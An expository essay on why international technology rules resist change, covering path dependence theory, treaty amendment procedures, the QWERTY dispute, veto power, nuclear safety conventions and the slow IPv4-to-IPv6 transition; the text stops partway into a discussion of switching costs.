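# Why International Technology Rules Are Hard to Change: Path Dependence in Setting and Revising Global Norms

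## What it means for an international rule to be sticky

International technology rules are the treaties, specifications and shared expectations that states, companies and researchers in different countries use to coordinate what they build and how they use it. Their authors often write them while a technology is young, and many of the rules outlast the conditions those authors had in mind. For example, a 1949 road traffic treaty requires every vehicle to have a driver, which was easy to agree on when no machine could drive.

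A rule is sticky if it stays in place even when many of those it governs would prefer another. The usual explanation is path dependence, in which early choices make it harder to switch later. That is sometimes right, but a rule can also last for other reasons, such as that it works, and we need some terms to tell these explanations apart.

### Kinds of rule

A norm, the broadest term, is a shared expectation about how states, firms or researchers should behave, whether or not it is law. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, stresses that the expectation must be shared, so a government cannot create a norm by announcing one. For example, American officials spoke out against hacking by states to steal commercial secrets, but on her account a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20, a club of large economies, signed on. People can feel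 pressure to follow a norm they dislike, such as wearing a necktie to a formal occasion. Some norms come from campaigners, such as Henry Dunant, who in 1863 proposed the ideas now at the heart of the Geneva Conventions on war. Others come from professional societies, which teach their members what counts as good practice, and a few grow out of habit without anyone intending them.

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products or networks work together, and following it is usually voluntary. One standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes the Simple Network Management Protocol, which administrators use to monitor and control the devices on a network. Finnemore observes that repeated use created the widespread preference for this protocol. The specification is a technical standard, but the expectation that everyone will use it is a norm, and a committee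 can rewrite the specification much more easily than it can change the expectation.

Treaties are the most formal kind of international rule. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title (convention, protocol, covenant). States usually negotiate treaties at a conference or inside a UN agency. For example, a UN conference in Vienna drafted the Convention itself over two sessions, in 1968 and 1969. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it.

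Soft law means written international commitments that are not legally binding, such as principles, guidelines and codes. For example, a UN Group of Governmental Experts has set out voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace. UN agencies produce a lot of soft law, as do clubs of states like the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their controls on arms exports. Such clubs often have no other option, because a body that states set up through a non-binding understanding has authority to adopt only non-binding standards, according to an article from E-International Relations. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare add that soft law is useful when the future is uncertain, and that later negotiations often make it more precise and obligatory.

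Governments have moved towards less formal kinds of rules, partly because formal ones are sticky. *Evolution of Selected International Norms Since the 19th Century*, a graphic from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes many norms since the 1990s as resting on frameworks that did not always need ratification, a state's formal consent to a treaty. Finnemore reports a widespread fear in the US government that a cyber treaty would lock in an undesirable outcome.

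An informal rule can be hard to get rid of, even when the law forbids people to follow it. Many American states had already outlawed duelling when Alexander Hamilton and Aaron Burr rowed to New Jersey for their duel in 1804. *The dynamics of costly social norms* (Jindani and Young, 2023) lists duelling and footbinding among the customs that hurt the people who follow them but still last for a long time because of social pressure to conform.

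### Three claims about a rule that lasts

Someone who calls a rule "path dependent" may mean that it persists, that it persists because of early choices, or that it is worse than an available alternative. Each claim needs its own evidence. Scholars also conflate these claims. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* criticizes the use of the term for everything from the vague notion that history matters to lock-in, where switching would take more money or effort than anyone is willing to spend.

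Persistence is the easiest of these to show and the least informative. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, note that nearly every definition of an institution already includes persistence. We therefore learn little about a treaty clause from finding that it is seventy years old.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, offer the clearest way to distinguish the other two claims. They consider a choice *a₀*, made at time *t₀* from a set of options *A₀*. In the weakest sense, path dependence means only that *a₀* affects which options are available later. They then ask whether another option in *A₀* would have produced greater total net benefits, discounted to present value, and who knew it.

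- In first-degree path dependence, no other option would have done better. The early choice still governs the present, but nobody has lost by it.
- In second-degree path dependence, another option would have done better, but nobody could have known that at *t₀*. People regret the choice later and find it costly to undo.
- In third-degree path dependence, a better option was both known and feasible, then or later, and people still failed to take it.

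Their illustration is the contest between two formats for home video recorders, VHS and Beta, which VHS won. If the formats were equally good, and VHS won through some small accident that snowballed because people wanted to swap tapes, the case is first-degree. If Beta later turned out to be better in ways the early buyers could not foresee, it is second-degree. It is third-degree only if most buyers preferred Beta all along but did not know that others did, or if everyone today could gain by switching, after paying the costs, and still does not. (Liebowitz and Margolis do not think Beta was better. The example is there to sort the claims.)

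The second-degree story is the natural first guess for rules about new technology, since the drafters of the 1949 driver clause could hardly have considered driverless cars. But it remains a guess until someone rules out other reasons for the clause's survival. A rule may also last because it works. *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties 1969*, an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, predicted when the convention was nearly forty years old that it would stay unchanged for many more decades, because its clear and flexible drafting lets states adapt their practice without departing from the text. Hardly anyone would call such extreme persistence a problem.

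A rule may also persist because somebody powerful keeps defending it. Mahoney and Thelen deny that institutions perpetuate themselves, arguing that those who benefit have to keep mobilising support and that an institution becomes vulnerable when the balance of power shifts. A rule that survives this way depends on present politics, whatever its origins. Early choices help explain a rule only if a different plausible decision at the start would have led to a different rule today.

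Even good evidence that early choices shaped a rule does not establish whether the rule is bad. Countries drive on the left or the right largely because of old custom, and switching is expensive, but a country that drives on the left is not obviously worse off for it.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an "available" alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of organising a switch as a cost like any other, so if it exceeds the gain, no better alternative was available. By that test, almost any surviving clause in a treaty with 150 parties is efficient, even one that survives because a single government has a veto. The test seems too easy to pass. Comparing a real rule with an ideal one that no conference would adopt is no better. Anyone who claims that a rule is worse than an available alternative ought to name the alternative, the procedure that could have produced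 it, and the people who would have lost by it, since a rule that is bad for most of those it governs can be very good for a few. There is little evidence of this kind. In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets, but conceded that less is known outside them, where most international rules operate.

### Five routes of change

The most visible way to change a rule is formal amendment, where the parties agree to change the text. The Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the default procedure. It formally covers only treaties that states concluded after it took effect for them, though much of it restates existing practice. Every contracting state must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may join the negotiation, and an amendment does not bind a party that declines it. Suppose Chile accepts an amendment, Norway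 does not, and Kenya joins the treaty afterwards without stating a preference. Chile and Kenya then follow the new text with each other, and both follow the old text with Norway. A successful amendment can therefore leave two versions of a rule in force for as long as some parties decline the new one.

Treaties may replace the default procedures with their own. Some require consensus, so one objecting member can block a change. Others use tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent unless enough parties object by a deadline. Krisch (2021) argues in *The Dynamics of International Law Redux* that most formal procedures set requirements so high that timely adaptation is nearly impossible, and that even treaties that don't require unanimity tend to need majorities that are hard to assemble.

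Reinterpretation changes what a rule requires in practice while its text stays the same. The Convention allows this by requiring interpreters to take into account later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about a treaty's meaning. The UN's International Law Commission reads the provision strictly and gives less weight, if any, to practice that only some parties share. States and courts have gone further than that reading suggests. In *Emergent Flexibility in Institutional Development*, Buzas and Graham (2020) trace how creative users of the UN Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights changed rules that their designers meant to be rigid.

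Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that efforts to remove ambiguity from a rule can make it harder to apply to a technology its drafters never saw, even though lawyers usually prize precision. To test this, Canfil ran a randomised experiment, commissioning 450 trained legal professionals to write opinions totalling about 280,000 words. The experiment varied the novelty of the technology, the precision of the law and the political incentives.

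Layering means adding new rules on top of an old one without removing it. For example, two or more parties to a treaty may agree to modify it just between themselves, provided the treaty does not forbid this and the change leaves the other parties' rights and the treaty's basic purpose intact. Mahoney and Thelen open their book with an example from domestic politics, the British House of Lords. The Labour Party had good reason from the start to abolish a hereditary chamber but never did. The chamber still exists but plays a rather different role, after governments of different parties cut its powers in 1911, added life peers alongside the hereditary ones in 1958, and later removed most of the hereditary peers.

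Replacing a treaty with a new agreement is cleaner, at least in principle. If all the parties to a treaty conclude a later one on the same subject and intend it to govern that subject, the old treaty ends. If only some of them do, the old treaty still applies between any two of its parties unless both have joined the new one, much as when only some parties accept an amendment.

Exit means leaving a rule by withdrawing or by joining a rival arrangement. The default law makes withdrawal harder than one might expect. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. A state must normally leave the whole treaty, even if it objects to only one clause. A treaty also does not lapse merely because withdrawals leave it with fewer members than it needed to take effect.

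The same routes exist outside treaty law but are less formal. A standards body can revise a specification or publish a successor, and firms can ignore both. Norms have no text to amend. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz argue that norms seldom disappear outright. People modify or replace them, or they become obsolete as the activity they governed fades.

Formal amendment gets most of the attention but probably accounts for a minority of changes in international rules. In *The Many Paths of Change in International Law*, Krisch and Yildiz (2023) describe major new treaties as rare and shifts through reinterpretation or custom as more frequent. Customary law, which consists of rules that bind states because states widely follow them as law, can also change quickly. Krisch recounts that in the early 1990s most observers saw no basis in customary law for prosecuting individuals over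 acts in civil wars. By the end of the decade most accepted one, after the Security Council had set up a tribunal for Rwanda and judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had ruled on the point in the *Tadić* case.

*Change in International Law* (Krisch, Yildiz and Martínez Esponda, 2026) examines why such attempts succeed, combining close reading with statistics on 25 cases from eight areas of law. Success depended more on support from the institutions that people in the field treat as authorities than on broad support among states or even the backing of major powers. Because the study looks beyond treaty-making, it cannot settle how hard treaties are to amend, but it is strong evidence against assuming that a rule has stayed the same because its text has.

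### Measuring stickiness

One obvious measure of stickiness is the number of years from the first serious proposal for change to the change itself. It is concrete and easy to compare across cases, but it can make rules look easier to change than they are. If three out of ten rules under pressure changed after five, eight and eleven years, and the other seven are still unchanged after twenty, the average for completed changes is eight years, which leaves out all seven of the stuck rules. Researchers also have to decide which proposal was the first serious one, and whether to stop counting at adoption, legal effect or actual use. For the Convention on the Law of Treaties, which was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, choosing legal effect over adoption adds more than ten years to the count.

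Measuring stickiness by the share of proposals adopted avoids the problem with dates but creates a worse one. Delegates seldom spend effort on proposals they expect to lose, and gatekeepers keep others off the agenda, so a very sticky rule may attract hardly any proposals. The measure also counts all proposals equally, so a conference that adopts nine drafting corrections and rejects the one reform people have been asking for scores 90 percent.

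Neither number shows whether those under the rule want something else, and without evidence that they do, a rule's long life doesn't show that it is sticky. Votes, public statements and the positions of the likely winners and losers are better evidence. Compliance is a poor substitute because states may obey a rule they would gladly replace. Percy and Sandholtz also warn against taking compliance as a sign of a norm's strength.

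Reinterpretation is the hardest to measure, because it often has no date. Krisch and Yildiz count it as change whenever a position on what the law says becomes easier or harder to argue, which makes change a matter of degree. In the civil war example, the change could be dated to 1994, with the statute of the Rwanda tribunal, to 1995, with *Tadić*, or to 1998, when states wrote the new position into the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, although several important states were still resisting it.

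## Why rules become harder to change over time

A rule becomes harder to change because of what happens while it is in force, not because of its age alone. People may build equipment and careers around it, more states may join and gain a veto, those who profit from it may grow stronger, or everyone may stop questioning it. These processes are easy to confuse because they all leave the same text in force, but they lead to different predictions about when the rule will change and who will resist.

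### Increasing returns

With increasing returns, the benefit of following a rule grows as more actors follow it or invest in it. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains the idea with a Pólya urn model. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

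Suppose the first ball is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so red's share has risen from 50% to 67%, and the next ball will probably be red as well. If the urn later holds 50 balls of each colour, a red draw raises red's share only to 51 out of 101, or about 50.5%. Later draws therefore change the share less, and it settles at a level that depends mostly on the first few draws.

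The share of red balls can settle at any level. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls, and all possible numbers of red balls remain equally likely after every later draw. The urn is therefore as likely to end up 90% red as half red.

In this simple version, one colour seldom takes over completely. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) cites a theorem that, with stronger feedback, one colour's share approaches 100% with probability one. For example, the chance of drawing red might depend on the square of the number of red balls, so that a 60% share gives a 69% chance of another red. Nobody can tell at the start which colour will take over. The stronger version is a better model of a rule that is useful only if nearly everyone shares it.

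The economist W. Brian Arthur, on whose work Pierson draws, listed four properties of such processes. They are unpredictable, because early events are partly random and have large effects. They are inflexible, so a subsidy or a campaign achieves less the later it comes. They are nonergodic, which means that early accidents have lasting effects instead of cancelling out as random noise usually does. And they may be inefficient, because the winning option can bring smaller benefits in the long run than one that lost. The urn illustrates only the first three properties, since neither colour is better than the other.

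Arthur also named four conditions that produce increasing returns: large set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. For example, a treaty might require ships to carry a safety certificate. Each government pays once to create an inspectorate, and the inspectors get better with practice. Ports accept the certificate because other ports do, and shipyards design for it because they expect it to last. After thirty years, a better certificate would have to be enough of an improvement to justify repeating all this work and expense.

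David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extends the argument from machines to institutions. He likens an organisation's communication channels and codes to very durable equipment. He adds that shared experience lets people coordinate without anyone directing them, because each knows what the others expect.

Existing equipment can keep a rule in place even when experts dislike it, as happened with railway track gauges. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, builders of new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured another. Operators of established lines were reluctant to convert unless neighbouring lines did too. The internet's slow move to a new address format is a recent example of the same problem.

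If increasing returns explain a rule's survival, the rule should have been fairly easy to change when it was new, and the obstacle now should be the difficulty of getting everyone to switch together rather than a preference for the rule. Change should come when something outside the system makes switching easier. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, adds a test for historians, who need to show that several stable paths were open at the start and that whatever selected one of them had little to do with the consequences that interest us today.

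### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of lock-in, and economists have argued about it for forty years. In David's account, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes spent about six years improving a typewriter whose typebars (the metal arms that carry the letters) jammed when struck in quick succession. He rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals were selling typewriters with other layouts, and some of those machines could not jam in this way.

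Touch typing then developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers switched to that layout because changing a keyboard was cheap and retraining typists was expensive. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY. David concluded that it had standardised too early and on the wrong system. His main evidence was a set of US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on a rival layout, Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

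In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboard layouts, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, they identified significant flaws in the Navy study, and a 1956 test by the US General Services Administration found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak.

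The ten-day figure is also hard to reconcile with David's explanation. He argued that firms had little reason to retrain typists, who could take the new skill to another employer. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, a firm would profit even from typists who left after a few months. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey similarly asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched. David replied that this reasoning is circular, because the lack of a correction shows that nothing failed only if we already assume that markets correct their failures. He also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on those who doubt that markets get it right. These are fair points about markets in general, but they don't make the Navy study more reliable.

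Some laboratory evidence also supports those who doubt that lock-in happens easily. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, cites an experiment in which people chose between competing platforms. In sixty runs, they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start. However, they could switch without having to rebuild factories or repeal laws.

David (2000) replied more fully in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that his critics had attacked the wrong claim. He defines path dependence as a property of a process, whatever the quality of the result. A system is locked in when it has reached a stable state that it will not leave without an outside shock, and that state may be the best one available. He also objects to Liebowitz and Margolis's category of third-degree path dependence. He argues that examples are scarce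 because sensible people would rarely pass up a switch that was worth its full cost. The definition also leaves out the cost of escaping, which people might have avoided by choosing differently at the start.

Later work has made the origin of QWERTY look much less accidental. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often a typist copying *A Tale of Two Cities* on an early Remington would have hit two neighbouring typebars in a row. This would have happened about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak on the same machine, and once every 14 with an alphabetical layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, conclude that QWERTY was near-optimal for the machines of its day. They also examined about 600 letters and other documents connected with Sholes and his partner, but found only a few minor references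 to keyboard design, so Kay's counts are the stronger evidence.

Galbraith and Kay take this as a reason to stop using QWERTY as the model case of path dependence. It is a good reason to stop calling the layout a blunder, but QWERTY still fits David's definition of an accident. He means a choice that people made for reasons unrelated to what is now at stake, such as preventing jams in 1873. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) had earlier read his own experiments as strong support for David and Arthur. QWERTY may have been an excellent solution to a problem that disappeared with later machines. The same could be true of many old technology rules, whose drafters need not have made any mistake.

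### From markets to politics

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue, without relying on the keyboard case, that markets seldom stay with a bad choice for long, because investors who see that another option is better in the long run can back it early and profit later. Pierson thinks this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing products but little for institutions, since nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital to build one.

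Pierson gives four reasons why politics should be especially prone to increasing returns. First, most political projects need many people to act together, so each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do. Someone who might join a new party, for example, will hold back if nobody else seems likely to join. Second, politics is full of binding rules, and people acquire skills and form organisations to suit them. Third, those in authority can rewrite the rules in their own favour, which turns a small advantage into a large one. Fourth, politics has nothing like a price to measure success, so it is hard to tell what works, and people tend to keep the beliefs they started with.

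Mistakes also last longer in politics, according to Pierson. Political institutions rarely have competitors that could draw people away. The drawbacks of changing an institution fall on current politicians, while the benefits usually go to their successors. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to work on the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension system, because he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. People also design institutions to be hard to change, either to constrain opponents who may win the next election or to make their own promises believable.

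Pierson's evidence that organisations persist is suggestive at best. He cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that ever enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten still passed that threshold about a century or more later. Increasing returns would explain this, but so would people still liking what these associations offered.

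Pierson wrote mainly about domestic politics, so his argument also needs adjusting before it is applied to rules between states. A government can sometimes force everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it moved to the metric system, but no world government can do this for a treaty. But Pierson also argues that domestic rules persist partly because those bound by them cannot leave, and states can leave many international arrangements. Coordinating a change should therefore be harder between states than within one, though escaping a bad rule may be easier.

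### Blocking power

A rule can also survive because too many parties have to agree to change it. If each member of an organisation has a 98% chance of accepting a proposed change, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is about 49% with 35 members (0.98³⁵) and about 2% with 190 (0.98¹⁹⁰). With 190 members, each would have to be about 99.6% likely to accept for the chance of unanimous agreement to reach 50%.

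This calculation does not include the rule's age. Vetoes therefore explain why a rule is hard to change, but not why it gets harder, unless the membership grows or the members' interests diverge. Unlike the increasing-returns explanation, the veto explanation also predicts that a new voting procedure can make a rule easier to change even if nobody's costs or preferences have changed. With the same 0.98 and a three-quarters majority, the proposal would almost certainly pass. Tacit acceptance, which some road traffic treaties use, also makes amendments easier to adopt.

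The assumption of independence is unrealistic because states bargain. Sponsors of a proposal talk to likely objectors before the vote and redraft the parts they dislike. They can also offer a concession on an unrelated matter, which works when the receiving state gains more from it than the giving state loses. Allies also tend to decide together. If all 190 states followed one leader that had a 98% chance of accepting, the chance of unanimity would be 98% instead of 2%. Under a consensus rule, a state that does not care can stay silent, and silence is easier to obtain than active support.

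Bargaining can also make agreement harder, because a government that knows its consent is indispensable may hold out for concessions, even on a change it likes. The 2% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small doubts add up when nobody addresses them, and is not an estimate of how often real organisations reach unanimity.

States accept such demanding procedures because they might not cooperate at all without them. Pierson gives the European Union's unanimity requirements as an example of an obstacle to reform that also makes cooperation possible. A government may sign a treaty only because others cannot later rewrite it against its wishes.

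Some actors can block a change without a formal veto. Capoccia argues in *When do institutions "bite"?* that those who control the timing of reform can delay a decision until public interest fades, after which reformers struggle to keep their coalition together. In an international organisation, a chair or a few members may have this power if they can keep an item off the next agenda.

### Power and distribution

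Rules also benefit some parties more than others, and those who benefit most have a reason to defend them. In a 1991 article on global communications, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states often agree that they should cooperate but disagree about the terms. Several possible arrangements would each leave everyone better off than having none, but each favours different countries. Krasner argued that powerful states get the terms they want because they can influence who takes part, who moves first and what happens to those who refuse.

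One explanation is that a rule lasts only while strong states gain from it, much as Mahoney and Thelen argue about institutions in general. If so, a rising state should be able to change the rule even if switching is expensive. If increasing returns kept the rule in place instead, that expense would deter the rising state too. The power-based explanation also implies that a rule should change quickly once strong states start to lose from it.

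There is good evidence that states take positions that suit their own capabilities. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) gives several examples. Countries with advanced spaceflight technology favour rules that let them keep the commercial benefits, while countries without it want a share of those benefits. Governments with strong agricultural biotechnology industries prefer rules that don't restrict exports of genetically modified food, while those with weak industries favour precaution. These patterns show who benefits from a rule, but not that the rule has lasted because of them. To show that, we would need evidence that the beneficiaries defended the rule, or that it fell when they weakened.

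Groups can also gain power through the rules. Pierson describes how a group that starts with a small advantage may use its authority to increase that advantage until its opponents no longer bother to fight. Open conflict then disappears, even though the losers are as unhappy as before. If this is right, people will complain least about some of the most unequal rules.

### Rules that nobody questions

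People may also stop asking for change because they have come to take a rule for granted. In 1998 Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a three-stage life cycle for norms. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a new norm. Once enough states have adopted it, which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest is roughly a third of them, a cascade follows in which other governments join, partly to protect their reputations. In the last stage, internalisation, following the norm becomes a habit and people rarely debate it.

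Pierson's account of political beliefs suggests one way rules might become harder to change. People use "mental maps" to make sense of a complicated world, and they absorb information more readily when it fits those maps. They also share the maps with colleagues, so anyone who abandons one becomes harder to understand. Capoccia adds that some institutions entrench cultural categories, such as ideas about who deserves what, so firmly that people condemn anyone who reinterprets the rules. Recruits to a profession may learn its rules as part of being competent, without hearing that alternatives existed.

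A rule that survives through vetoes should have many failed proposals to change it, whereas an internalised rule should have few, because hardly anyone proposes a change. Challenges to an internalised rule should come mostly from outsiders, or after an event that makes the habit look strange.

A lack of proposals to change a rule is weak evidence that people accept it, since those who expect to lose seldom make any. Private letters and interviews can help to show whether they accept the rule or have given up, as can their behaviour once an obstacle disappears. If a committee changes its voting rule and five proposals arrive within a year, its members had not accepted the old policy and were waiting for a chance to change it.

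### Weak at first, stuck later

Technology adds a problem of timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, a government can still steer it but doesn't know enough about its future harm to justify acting. By the time the harm is clear, control has become expensive and slow.

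Rabitz applies this to relations between states and also explains why early international rules tend to be weak. First, when a technology is new, governments cannot be sure what it will do, whether engineers can make it work, or whether it will be profitable, so they disagree about what is at stake. Second, a few countries own most of the technology and see mainly its benefits, while the rest see mainly the risks that cross their borders. As a result, they can usually all agree only on soft law.

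As the technology matures, governments understand it better and more countries acquire it, which should make stronger agreements possible. But by then companies, ministries and laws have developed around the technology, creating lock-in. Early soft law contributes to this lock-in because negotiators start from existing guidelines. Rabitz therefore expects rules to become more legally binding while their substance hardly changes.

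His example of the early stage is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. He finds no sign of lock-in, because the products are only slowly reaching the market and no single industry represents the field. Even so, the international rules are thin. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, and the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted decisions that mostly restate existing commitments. A handful of industrialised countries and China dominate the research. Countries with little capacity have asked for access to the technology or protection from its risks, and the United States has resisted rules that would weaken its companies' intellectual property or require heavy risk assessments.

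Rabitz illustrates the later stage with nuclear safety. By 1978 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and monitors civilian nuclear energy, had non-binding safety standards. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Within a year states had adopted two conventions, one on early notice of accidents and one on assistance afterwards. Neither dealt with preventing accidents, and both largely turned existing non-binding practice into law. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, and a convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste in 1997. These too mostly gave legal force to existing provisions, and the 1994 convention has only weak procedures for reporting and review. Rabitz takes this limited response to a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as a sign of lock-in.

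Rabitz's conclusion assumes that without lock-in, states would have agreed on something better. The scholars he cites make a reasonable case that stronger monitoring would improve safety, but governments may have refused foreign supervision of their power stations simply because they wanted to keep such decisions at home. In that case, the rules would have been just as weak with no installed base.

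Sovereignty doesn't seem to fully explain the weak safety rules either. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states let IAEA inspectors into their nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement for wider inspections, and many states have since accepted it. Governments can evidently tolerate foreign inspectors in a mature nuclear industry. A more likely explanation is that powerful states badly wanted to stop the spread of weapons, and nobody with comparable influence pushed as hard for safety inspections. Rabitz also cites the scholar Kamminga, who blames the weak safety rules on the nuclear industry's preferences. Both points fit an explanation based on power at least as well as one based on lock-in.

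Negotiating records could help settle whether lock-in or concern about sovereignty held the rules back. As of 2024, only 32 countries had operating reactors, so most governments had no nuclear power industry to protect. If lock-in was the cause, the records should show those governments pressing for much stronger oversight and the rest resisting. If sovereignty was the cause, they should show that many governments without reactors were also reluctant, for fear of setting a precedent.

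The theory is also hard to refute. It predicts weak rules early on, because states cannot agree, and weak rules later, because of lock-in, so weak rules at any date seem to confirm it. A test would need a technology that governments understood well and many countries possessed before lock-in began. If the rules were still weak, something else would have to explain them. The early obstacles also may not always fade. Some seventy years after nuclear power began, half the world's reactors are in China, France and the United States. Uncertainty can sometimes help, since a government that does not know whether it will gain or lose from a technology has a reason to want rules that are fair to both winners and losers.

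Rabitz allows that deals across unrelated issues can sometimes produce ambitious rules, and he does not claim that failure is inevitable. His cases best support the narrower observation that later treaties often copy earlier guidelines. That alone is a good reason to take care over soft law, including what states are now writing for AI, where he expects the early obstacles to be severe.

### The problem of gradual change

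Critics of path dependence, including Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney, object that it explains stability much better than change. If a rule becomes more secure every year, only an outside shock can change it, yet many rules change slowly from within. Capoccia summarises the kinds of gradual change these critics have identified. Besides layering and reinterpretation, these kinds include drift, in which people deliberately leave a rule alone while the world around it changes. For example, a treaty that caps compensation at a fixed sum will protect victims less as prices rise, and those who pay the compensation can benefit just by blocking updates.

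The objection works well against the urn, where nobody can remove or repaint a ball. It is less damaging to path dependence as David understands it, because he describes people constantly patching the systems they inherit, within limits set by earlier choices. Before the year 2000, for instance, programmers repaired, at huge expense, old software that stored years as two digits. What they had to repair depended on choices others had made decades earlier. David also treats a single turning point followed by lock-in as an idealisation, and expects real histories to contain several turning points.

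Capoccia worries about treating rules as too easy to change. If they bend whenever coalitions shift or people stop complying, it is hard to see what the rules themselves contribute. Rules do sometimes constrain even the powerful, and he wants to know when. Part of the disagreement is only about what counts as a substantial change. The Convention on Nuclear Safety turned voluntary standards into legal obligations. A treaty lawyer would call that a substantial reform, but it may have changed little at plants that already met the standards.

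## Internet addresses: the slow move from IPv4 to IPv6

The internet's move from IPv4 to IPv6, which has longer addresses, has taken decades even though almost nobody opposed it and no government could veto it. In 1990, engineers foresaw a shortage of addresses, and by 1994 they had agreed on a solution. By 2026, only about half of internet users had IPv6, and hardly anyone could do without IPv4.

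### Why the addresses ran out

An IP address is a number that a network uses to deliver data to the right place. Computers send data in small packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and receiver. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the technical standard for these packets, and IPv4, the version most of the internet was built on, dates from 1981. Its addresses are 32 bits long. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses, fewer than one for each person alive.

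The network had outgrown its addresses once before. *IPv6* (Huston, 2012) recounts that the 1969 design of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, used 8-bit addresses, enough for 256 machines. Its operators moved to 32-bit addresses on a single day, 1 January 1983, by shutting down every machine and restarting it with the new protocol. Nobody could do that with today's internet, which consists of many thousands of independent networks.

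By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and one forecast predicted that a popular class of address block would run out in 1994. *The IPv6 transition* (2024), by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, describes the first response. Engineers replaced a few fixed block sizes with variable ones, so that organisations no longer received far more addresses than they needed, and regional registries began to ration the remaining addresses. These measures delayed the crisis by a decade or more.

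For the longer term, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wanted a new protocol. A session at its July 1993 meeting decided that "any option of letting the market decide was unacceptable" (quoted in Kuerbis and Mueller, *The Hidden Standards War*, 2019). By 1994 the IETF had chosen the least ambitious of several designs, which became IPv6. It was essentially IPv4 with 128-bit addresses, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. APNIC dates the first complete specification to December 1998.

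The IETF could publish a standard but could not make anyone install it, so adoption depended on the market after all. An engineer at the technology company BBN had warned in 1994 that the new protocol might offer too little to compete with IPv4 once devices for sharing addresses arrived. IBM warned that users would not upgrade without a compelling business reason.

### Why the two versions cannot talk to each other

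An IPv4 packet has 32 bits for the destination address, so a machine that understands only IPv4 cannot send anything to a 128-bit IPv6 address. A device with only an IPv6 address cannot reach an IPv4-only website either, as Guérin and Hosanagar (2010) explain in *Fostering IPv6 Migration Through Network Quality Differentials*. The device asks the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names into addresses, for the site's IPv6 address. If the site has none, the device has nowhere to send its request.

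Guérin and Hosanagar call IPv6's incompatibility with IPv4 probably the biggest mistake in its specification, but the designers may not have had a choice. According to Kuerbis and Mueller, the January 1995 proposal still promised that the new protocol would work with IPv4, and the designers dropped that goal when they found no way to make the two address sizes interoperate. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) likewise reports that early attempts at a protocol that could absorb IPv4 unchanged were not viable. Existing machines would have had room for only 32-bit addresses whatever the IETF designed. The transition plan was the weaker part of the IETF's work, and APNIC says it received little thought because people expected IPv6 to take off as IPv4 had.

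### The switching game

In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) use the term "excess inertia" for users' reluctance to leave an old standard even when a new one would be better. If users have to switch gradually, the first to switch bear most of the disadvantages of being incompatible with everyone else.

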